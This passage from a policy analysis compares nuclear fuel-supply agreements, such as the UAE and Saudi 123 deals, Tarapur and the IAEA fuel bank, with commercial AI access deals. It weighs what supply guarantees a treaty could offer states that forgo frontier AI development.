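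None of the AI access deals had to pass a congressional review like the one for nuclear cooperation agreements. The delay from such a review has some value for a recipient, because a later administration will find it harder to disown a commitment that Congress has examined. But Congress can still change the law afterwards, as it did to India.

### The UAE gives up enrichment

The idea behind the UAE agreement predated it. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reported in 2009 that the United States and others had argued for years that only a few countries should enrich uranium. Under this proposal, the rest would receive assurances of fuel supply to discourage them from building their own enrichment plants.

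The UAE had already announced that it would buy fuel on the world market and neither enrich nor reprocess. Article 7 of its 123 agreement with the United States made that policy a legal obligation, the first of its kind in such an agreement. A senator at *Senate Hearing 111-331* stressed that it was "not merely a pledge". If the UAE breaks the obligation, the United States may stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied, and end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

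The United States made a looser commitment than the UAE, which accepted a firm ban. Under the *Agreement for Cooperation* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2009), the United States "shall endeavor to take such actions as are necessary and feasible" to ensure a reliable fuel supply. "Endeavor" requires only an effort, and "feasible" leaves room to argue that a particular action was too difficult. Cooperation is also subject to each country's laws and licensing rules.

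Even so, that duty is stronger than the American promise to "facilitate" an AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, because it is part of a binding agreement, specifies what the UAE should receive, and lasts for 30 years. If the United States did nothing during a fuel shortage, the UAE could reasonably accuse it of a breach.

The agreement also helps the UAE hold a reserve of fuel. It limits the amount of fuel to what both governments agree the reactors need, but that amount can include fuel stored to keep the reactors running continuously. The governments must also take account of the constraints that result from the UAE's decision not to enrich or reprocess when they set the amount. This gives the UAE a good argument for holding more fuel than a country that could make its own.

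The UAE did not rely on the United States alone. A South Korean company led the construction of its four reactors at Barakah, and in 2012 the state nuclear company signed fuel contracts worth about $3 billion with six suppliers, including French, Russian and British companies. A state buying frontier AI would struggle to spread its risk across so many suppliers and countries.

The UAE also gave up relatively little, because it had no enrichment plant and could buy fuel more cheaply than it could make it. The value to the UAE of developing the technology on its own, R in the earlier calculation, was small, so a modest promise of supply could be enough. The precedent therefore applies better to the many states with no frontier AI programme than to the few that could build one.

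### Better terms for a neighbour

The UAE also asked for protection against a rival getting a better deal. The United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If one of those states gets better terms, the UAE may ask for the details and for consultations on amending its own agreement. It does not automatically receive the better terms, or a right to start enriching uranium during the consultations.

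Saudi Arabia's agreement now tests that clause. The two energy ministers signed it on 22 July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Like the UAE's, it lasts 30 years, but it does not ban enrichment or reprocessing. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), enrichment in the kingdom would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it made commercial sense. Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) says that enrichment would initially be limited to below 5%, and that the limit could rise to 20% after further review and approval.

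Saudi Arabia also avoids the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to sites a state has not declared. The UAE had to bring one into force before it could receive American exports. The Saudi deal has a separate safeguards agreement instead, but the Arms Control Association objects in *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) that it strengthens monitoring only where the two countries work together. For example, inspectors would gain no extra access to a Saudi workshop that developed centrifuges without nuclear material.

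The United States has also been cautious in this bargain. *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) cites an administration memo, seen by NPR, that describes a legal pathway for cooperation on the fuel cycle but no obligation to transfer the technology. Saudi Arabia has kept an option, but has no guarantee that Washington will help it use it.

As of 4 December, the Senate was expected to vote within days on a resolution to block the agreement, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026), an Associated Press story. Congressional aides expected a close result but doubted that opponents could override a veto. Unless the resolution succeeded, the agreement could take effect after 14 December, or a day earlier by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's count.

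The two governments would then still have to exchange diplomatic letters. President Trump says the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states normalised relations with Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, but the president could presumably enforce it by withholding the US letter. A recipient can therefore face a new demand even after negotiating a full agreement and getting it through Congress.

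Saudi Arabia had leverage that few forgoing states would have. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the kingdom had long said it could turn to China or Russia instead. By holding out, it obtained terms that the UAE had given up in 2009. Homeland Security News Wire's *U.S.‑Saudi Nuclear Deal Invites Proliferation Risks … Unless Safeguards Are Written In* (2026) notes that the UAE may now seek to renegotiate. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat relayed an unconfirmed *New York Times* report that the UAE already wanted to.

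An AI treaty would have the same problem if its first members accepted strict limits and later members negotiated looser ones. A right to consultations would do little for the early members. A stronger clause would automatically give them any better supply terms that later members received. Extending permission to develop frontier AI in the same way would be unsafe, because one exception would then release everyone from the limits.

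### The ten terms compared

The table applies the checklist to the UAE nuclear agreement and to the AI deals as a group.

| Term | UAE nuclear agreement, 2009 | AI access deals, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | Offered in part: the US government answers for its own efforts | Mostly vague or withheld; US federal contracts have an answerable contractor |
| Beneficiary | Offered: the UAE and authorised companies | Offered in school programmes; often vague elsewhere |
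| Service | Offered: reactors, parts and low-enriched uranium | Often a named product, but rarely a right to a particular model |
| Quantity | Vague: a ceiling based on need, with no minimum | Mostly vague; Kazakhstan's 165,000 licences a year are an exception |
| Price | Vague: left to commercial contracts | Offered in US federal deals and to some school users |
| Duration | Offered: 30 years | Mostly vague; the longest stated agreement on AI services runs for five years |
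| Conditions | Offered: detailed rules, including no enrichment or reprocessing | Offered in part, mainly on data, security and banned uses |
| Suspension | Offered for breach of the enrichment ban; vague for refused licences | Mostly vague or withheld |
| Remedy | Withheld for fuel: the supply clause provides no compensation | Mostly vague or withheld; US agencies can recover some removal costs |
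| Publication | Offered: full text, with a classified annex to the assessment | Offered for the British memoranda; mostly vague elsewhere |

The nuclear agreement is strongest on duration, conditions and publication. It is not much better than the AI deals on quantity or remedy, the terms a recipient would need most in a shortage. Quantity is even more precise in some AI deals, because the company is selling accounts, which can be counted.

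Consent rights are another large difference. The United States needs them for nuclear material because it loses physical control once a shipment arrives. A supplier of hosted AI keeps control and can stop the service. Consent rights would matter if the recipient held a copy of the weights, since the supplier might want a veto over changes to the model or its transfer to another country.

The nuclear record is also less open than the table suggests. The law requires both foreign affairs committees to hold hearings but does not require them to be public. According to the Arms Control Association, Congress had held no public hearings on the Saudi agreement by the end of November. The association's paper *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) adds that two side letters remain classified and probably contain details about enrichment. Another state would want to read those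 letters before comparing its terms with Saudi Arabia's.

### Fuel for Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed that for 30 years it would sell India the enriched uranium for a new power station at Tarapur. India agreed to run the station on American fuel. The United States made a firmer promise to India than to the UAE, because it committed to selling the fuel and not just to trying to ensure a supply.

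India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, not from the Tarapur plant. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which stopped exports of reactor fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India allowed inspectors into Tarapur but refused to open its other facilities.

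The new law applied to existing agreements, so it overrode a promise that still had 15 years to run. It included a grace period and let the president make exceptions. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license about 38 tons of fuel for Tarapur, and President Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipment, but the Senate let it proceed by 48 votes to 46. The dispute ended in 1982, when the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

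American officials had a serious case, because India had received the heavy water for peaceful purposes and then used the reactor to make material for an explosive. A state that kept its nonproliferation promises would have been less likely to lose its supply. But the 1963 agreement did not require India to accept inspections at all its nuclear facilities. Congress added that condition after India had built a power station that depended on American fuel.

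Tarapur kept running on fuel from a replacement supplier after American supply ended, but the United States maintained that India still needed its consent to reprocess the station's used fuel. It did not give that consent, so the used fuel accumulated in storage. A ministry that loses access to a hosted model might face a smaller version of this problem if its contract still restricts what it can do with the model's past output.

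Investing in the supplier would not necessarily have helped. *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (Mills, 2026) cites Iran's experience with Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France. Iran lent about $1 billion towards the plant in the 1970s and took an indirect stake of about 10%. After the 1979 revolution Iran cancelled much of its nuclear programme, and when it later wanted enriched uranium, France would not deliver it. Iran eventually recovered its money. The UAE's investment in American data centres might likewise leave it with a valuable asset but no computing at home.

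### India's assurances in 2008

India had Tarapur in mind when it negotiated a new 123 agreement, which came into force in December 2008 and runs for 40 years. Its passage on fuel is much more detailed. The United States would support India in building a strategic reserve to cover disruptions over the lifetime of its reactors, and would join India in seeking a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA. If supply still failed, the two countries would convene a group of friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore it.

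If one supplier stopped deliveries, the recipient could draw on its reserve until other suppliers replaced the fuel. A similar clause for AI might commit the home state to letting a recipient store a fallback model and helping it find another provider.

But the legal force of the assurances is doubtful. When President Bush sent the agreement to Congress, he described the assurances as political commitments that the text did not make legally binding. The Hyde Act, passed in 2006 to permit the deal, said any fuel reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements". India could read the agreement as allowing a reserve that would last the lifetime of its reactors, while Congress may have meant a much smaller one.

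The agreement is firmer on what happens if the relationship breaks down. Either side may end the agreement with a year's notice, and may stop cooperating sooner if consultations fail. If the United States demands the return of its material or equipment, it must first pay fair market value and the cost of removal. This compensation covers what India returns, but not the electricity its reactors would no longer produce.

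Nobody has tested the assurances, since no American-built reactor has opened in India under the agreement. Buying uranium from countries such as Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada protects India from another American cutoff better than the disputed assurances do. These purchases became possible in September 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, exempted India from its usual requirement of safeguards on all nuclear activities.

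### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns a reserve of reactor fuel material for states that lose their supply. The reserve, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (up to 4.95% uranium-235). France's Orano delivered the first part in October 2019, and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom completed the stock that December.

Voluntary contributions of about $150 million paid for the bank, which protects states without enrichment plants of their own. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, gave $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett. The United States gave almost as much, and the UAE gave $10 million.

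A state can buy from the bank if it meets these conditions:

- Its supply for a nuclear power station has stopped, and it cannot get fuel on the commercial market, from another state or by any other means.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, covering all its nuclear material.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of declared nuclear material in its most recent safeguards conclusions.
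- The IAEA's board is not considering a safeguards problem in that state.

The buyer pays the market price in advance so that the IAEA can replace the uranium. The buyer may use the material only to make fuel for power generation and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's agreement, but it does not have to give up enrichment in general. India would not qualify, because it has safeguards on only part of its nuclear programme.

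The bank is a small backstop. The IAEA estimates that the bank's stock could run a 1,000-megawatt reactor for about three years. At the same rate, the UAE's four reactors, which total about 5,600 megawatts, would use it up in a little over six months. No state is publicly known to have drawn on it. That may be because the market has worked well, but it also means nobody has seen how quickly the IAEA would release the fuel.

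The plan for the fuel bank included the host country's consent from the start. Kazakhstan made an agreement with the IAEA that gives the bank legal protection, and the IAEA arranged transport through Russia and China. An AI reserve would likewise need advance agreements with any state that could block transfer of the weights or cut connections to the servers.

### Where the analogy fails

A fuel cutoff gives a state time to react. Power reactors commonly refuel every 12 to 24 months, so a newly refueled reactor can run for a year or more before it needs another delivery. A hosted AI service can stop within hours, as Anthropic's did in June 2026.

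Nuclear fuel also goes out of date more slowly than AI models. Uranium bought this year would still work in the same reactor in ten years, so the UAE's agreement did not need to include a right to improved fuel. But few ministries would want to depend on a ten-year-old model. A recipient of frontier AI would therefore have to settle in advance whether it was entitled to new versions and who would decide whether a version was good enough.

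Model weights are also harder to account for than nuclear material. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, measure the uranium and check the figures against records, but anyone with access to a set of weights can copy it and leave the original in place. A right to demand weights back, like the American right over nuclear material, would therefore mean little, because returning one copy does not show that the recipient has no others.

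The difference that most affects the bargain is that useful and dangerous abilities are harder to separate in a frontier model than in nuclear power. Reactor fuel lets the UAE generate electricity while the enrichment technology stays with the supplier, and uranium enriched to only 5% cannot fuel a bomb. A model that finds flaws in software, however, can help a defender or an attacker. An AI supplier therefore has a much stronger security reason than a supplier of ordinary reactor fuel to withhold the service it promised.

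Several countries sell enrichment services, but most leading AI developers are under US jurisdiction. When the United States stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur plant, France could supply it instead. A country that loses access to a frontier AI model may find that another supplier is subject to the same government or sells a weaker model.

### A partial stockpile for AI

Supporters of access guarantees can reply that reserved computing capacity and model weights held in escrow would act as a partial stockpile, which would not need to match the newest service to keep a hospital or tax office working.

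Reactors use up fuel, but a model in such a reserve could answer any number of questions without using up its weights. Its computing capacity would limit how many it could answer at once. A fuel reserve holding a tenth of a country's annual needs could meet full demand for about 36 days. An AI reserve with a tenth of the normal computing capacity could serve only the most important tenth of demand, but could do so for as long as the chips lasted. The recipient would have to choose those uses before an emergency.

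Regular deposits would partly solve the ageing problem. If the supplier had to place each new model in escrow within three months of release, the reserve would be at most three months behind at a cutoff. But the home state would have to agree to each deposit, so the reserve would protect the recipient's existing services better than its access to frontier models.

If the institution ran the models itself, inspectors would monitor the servers and the people who controlled them instead of weighing nuclear material. They could check who had used the models, but they could not be as sure that nobody had taken a copy as they can be that nobody has taken uranium.

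The fuel bank's rules could be a starting point for deciding who may draw on such a reserve. A state would qualify if it had lost its service, was complying with the treaty and paid the running costs. But the IAEA's bank sells only after a state has failed to find fuel elsewhere. That delay is acceptable for a reactor with months of fuel left. For a hospital whose software has just stopped working, the reserve would have to take over within hours, and the institution would have to check the state's eligibility afterwards.

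## How far commercial deals can show what a treaty could offer

Nuclear cooperation agreements contain promises between states, but about a different technology. The AI access deals concern the right technology, but most of the promises come from companies. An argument from those deals to a treaty would run like this:

1. Suppliers have accepted certain terms in access deals.
2. A forgoing state would ask for similar terms in a treaty.
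3. A treaty could therefore obtain those terms.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because a company selling a service and a government giving up some of its freedom to act have different reasons for agreeing. The deals are good evidence of what a treaty could offer only if the two kinds of bargain are similar enough.

### What suppliers have accepted

The table takes the firmest precedent for each term from the AI deals and combines them into a single offer.

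| Term | Firmest precedent | What a forgoing state would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | US federal contracts: the prime contractor is answerable | A state answerable for the supply of models: no precedent |
| Beneficiary | Malta: every citizen or resident who finishes a course | Cover for companies |
| Service | Anthropic's 2025 federal offer: frontier models with continuous updates | The same right for much longer than a year |
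| Quantity | Kazakhstan: at least 165,000 licences a year for three years | A minimum amount of use for each licence |
| Price | OpenAI's federal agreement: half price for 27 months | A limit on the list price |
| Duration | Abu Dhabi: five years | Public exit terms |
| Conditions | GSA's clause: binding rules on data | Agreed limits on permitted uses |
| Suspension | US federal contracts: the supplier must normally keep working during a dispute | Protection against an order from the home state: no precedent |
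| Remedy | GSA's clause: removal costs of up to 25% of the order if the contractor is at fault | Replacement supply, or payment after a government order: no precedent |
| Publication | UK memoranda: full text | The full text of a binding supply contract |

Commercial deals offer some protection on suspension and remedy, even though a supplier has little reason to limit its own exit. US agencies have some protection on both terms when the company causes the stoppage, and Google Cloud's ordinary terms promised 12 months' notice before it discontinued a service. The deals offer no protection against the supplier's home state, and this gap affects the guarantor as well. The closest precedent for such protection is Washington's promise to authorise up to 300,000 chips for Qatar, which does not cover models.

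Suppliers have therefore accepted most of the terms separately, but none has accepted them all together. The terms also affect each other. Anthropic could offer continuous updates for a dollar partly because the offer was short, and a sponsor pays for Kazakhstan's licences. A supplier would probably charge far more for a contract that combined updates, volume and a five-year term.

### What a forgoing state would ask for

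A forgoing state would need access for as long as the treaty restricted it, and the length of that period might be impossible to predict. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period for an AI agreement, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. If those conditions took ten years to meet, a state with a five-year supply contract would have no contract for half that time.

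The state would also want access for more users. A ban on frontier development would bind its companies, so its banks and manufacturers would need a reliable supply of frontier AI as much as its ministries would. Leicht observes in *Import Imperatives* that most of OpenAI's Stargate partnerships are limited in scope and not designed to supply entire national economies.

The second premise is therefore weak for a treaty as a whole, but it may hold for separate agreements made under it. Scher and colleagues expect an AI treaty to leave many details to such agreements, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each state and the IAEA. An agreement on access would have to specify accounts, products and data rules. Negotiators could copy much of that from the school and federal deals, but they would have no commercial model for the home state's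 promise.

### Why a treaty might obtain more

No recipient has given up anything comparable to a frontier AI programme. The UAE promised to finance American data centres and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, accepted limits on its cooperation with China, but it did not agree to stop developing AI. A government that fears a race might pay another state much more to hold back than a company would pay to win its business. OpenAI's announcement about Chile includes no compensation terms, but that is weak evidence about what a treaty could offer, because Chile gave up almost nothing that would call for compensation.

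This argument is strongest for states that could build frontier AI, but other states may also have something to bargain with. Finke's four-month notice period is a precaution against an outsider that starts building a frontier data centre. A state with cheap electricity and few AI researchers could promise not to host such a data centre.

The deals may also understate what a treaty could offer, because no state has financially guaranteed continued supply. The Atlantic Council reports that the American export programme includes new financing through the World Bank, the Export-Import Bank and a US development finance agency. This public money helps foreign customers buy American AI, but there is no sign that it would compensate them if the service stopped. A government could insure them against a cut-off if it valued the treaty enough.

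### Why a treaty might obtain less

Companies have offered low prices partly to win market share, and some American policy advisers want the United States to win market share too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) argues that the United States should become the world's default supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. Scholefield and colleagues note that benefit sharing may appeal to leading states for this reason.

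Companies made generous offers in 2025 because they were afraid of losing buyers to each other. A treaty could weaken that motive. Suppliers would have less need to offer good terms to a state that had agreed not to build its own frontier models. If China and the United States both joined, they might also compete less fiercely for customers.

The short terms are another reason for caution, because the cost of a long promise depends on what the supplier promises. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. But the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A supplier could therefore promise today's level of ability for ten years with some confidence, but it could hardly price a right to the best model of 2036, a problem that a one-year offer avoids.

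A treaty that slowed frontier work would also change the suppliers' finances. Woodward and Rogoyski put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. If investors withdrew because the next generation of models was illegal, a supplier might be unable to pay for the data centres needed by states that had forgone their own frontier development.

On the other hand, developers would no longer have to pay for ever larger training runs, and could use the chips to serve customers instead. They might still have improvements to sell. Finke points out that a cap on training computation would not stop progress, because data and algorithms would keep getting better. The existing deals cannot show which effect would be larger, since companies signed them while the industry was growing fast.

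### Which states would give up a live option

Most states would give up little by promising not to build frontier AI, because they could not build it anyway. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that only a handful of countries have the computing power, data, talent and capital to develop competitive frontier models. In June 2026 it counted 21 government-backed projects training weaker models from scratch. CNAS's August update (2026) adds that most countries recognise that a competitive model of their own is unrealistic.

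The main obstacle to developing frontier AI independently is scale. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* estimates that the United States and China control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, and uses 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. They conclude that no state other than the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability.

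If they are right, almost none of the states that would forgo frontier AI under a treaty could build it today, but more could later. States could pool their resources, as the EU is trying to do with a programme meant to raise €200 billion and build four or five sites of about 100,000 processors each. If each European state then agreed by treaty to forgo frontier AI, they would give up the option of building it together, even though none of them could have built it alone.

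Cheaper training could also make more states capable. If the computing needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, matching a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in four years, at today's computing prices. Even if a treaty stopped the frontier from advancing, many states would come within reach of it. They would give up more each year by keeping their promise not to build, so the access terms they accepted at signing might no longer satisfy them.

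The choice is easier for a state that remains far behind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that rapid adoption of AI can matter more to such countries than sovereignty over it. They would import frontier AI with or without a treaty, so even modestly better terms could be reason enough to sign one.

### A state with 100,000 officials

Suppose a hypothetical state signs the treaty, ends its AI programme and buys licences for 100,000 officials. At $191 each, the 2025 US schedule price for ChatGPT Enterprise, the licences are worth $19.1 million a year. What the state would lose in a cut-off depends on other figures, all invented here:

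- The service saves each official one hour a week for 45 weeks a year. At $20 an hour, the time is worth $90 million a year.
- After a cut-off, the state takes six months to move its officials to an open-weight model, at a cost of $500 each. It loses $45 million in time and $50 million in switching costs, or $95 million in total.
- A successful frontier programme of its own would have been worth $1 billion a year more to its economy than the open-weight model. That is 0.2% of an economy of $500 billion. Rebuilding the programme takes three years.

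If s is the chance that the abandoned programme would have succeeded, the expected loss from a cut-off is

$95 million + s × $3 billion.

The last column of the table assumes a 5% chance of a cut-off each year.

| Chance of success, s | Loss from a cut-off | Equivalent in years of licence fees | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $95 million | 5 | $5 million |
| 10% | $395 million | 21 | $20 million |
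| 50% | $1.6 billion | 84 | $80 million |

Doubling the licence price would add $19.1 million a year to the state's bill but barely change its losses in a cut-off. A supplier that capped its liability at one year's fees would cover a fifth of the loss in the top row and about 1% in the bottom row, where the loss equals 84 years of fees. No company is likely to promise that much to one customer, so a state with a good chance of building frontier AI would need another government to back the promise.

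The top row overstates what an incapable state risks by signing. The state would have bought foreign AI anyway, and a cut-off would have cost it the same $95 million without the treaty. Signing adds to its risk only if it leads the state to rely more on the service, or if the treaty restricts its fallback.

A capable state's loss includes any hardware it scrapped and the extra cost of rehiring its researchers, which the example leaves out. It does not include the price of a new cluster, because a state that never bought the chips still has the money.

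The $1 billion a year is the most disputable figure. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Europe was not, for the time being, significantly worse off without Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Leicht expects the difference to matter more in future, because small gaps in AI ability could put whole national industries at a disadvantage. If the figure were $100 million a year, the loss in the bottom row would fall from $1.6 billion to $245 million.

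The loss in the bottom row also depends on the three years assumed for a restart. A state that kept its researchers together and some chips idle might restart in one year, which would cut the loss to about $600 million. But the other parties could reasonably suspect that it was preparing to break the treaty.

### Negotiating for continuity

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to seek standing assurances like those for security of supply in energy and defence, as a coalition if possible. They want American export packages to include enforceable guarantees of continuity. Contracts should include notice and a transition period where a buyer can get them. Organisations should also use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and regularly test switching critical work to an open-weight model.

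They also ask supplier states to preserve access for allies' cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders when restricting it for everyone else. A short list of such users may be easier to agree on than a general exemption.

Leicht recommends framework agreements between governments and developers, with guarantees that extend to private companies' own contracts. He distinguishes three dangers and proposes a different protection for each:

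- **Price rises:** software that lets a customer change models.
- **Throttling, when a supplier short of chips slows the service:** providers in several countries.
- **A complete cut-off:** secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive work, and a weaker developer in an allied country as a fallback.

A treaty would need to cover throttling explicitly, because otherwise a supplier could make a service too slow to use without suspending it. A minimum speed and volume would give the recipient a standard to measure the service against.

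Leicht, Woodward and Rogoyski all tell importing states to use any leverage they have, such as control of a scarce material or component. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a state may be able to use such leverage only once before AI providers find other sources. A state therefore has reason to trade its leverage for a written guarantee before a crisis forces it to use that leverage as a threat.

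The age of the model a treaty promises may matter as much as the wording of the promise. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts that the United States will allow broad access to models below the frontier and be increasingly selective about access to the most advanced ones, with different assurances for different partners. A forgoing state might then find it easier to get a firm promise of a slightly older model than a weak promise of the newest. The firm promise may well be the better deal for a state that could not have built either model.

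Some proposals would reduce the supplier's power to cut off the service. In the allied partnership Belfield proposes, users could reach a model centrally through an API, or the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed entity in each member state, which would serve local users. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further and describes placing a model on another state's specially secured chips so that the supplier could not retract it and the recipient could use it privately.

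That arrangement would preserve access during a suspension, but only to the model already on the chips. The home state would have to give up its power to switch that model off, and a government that used this power in June 2026 would find that hard to accept.
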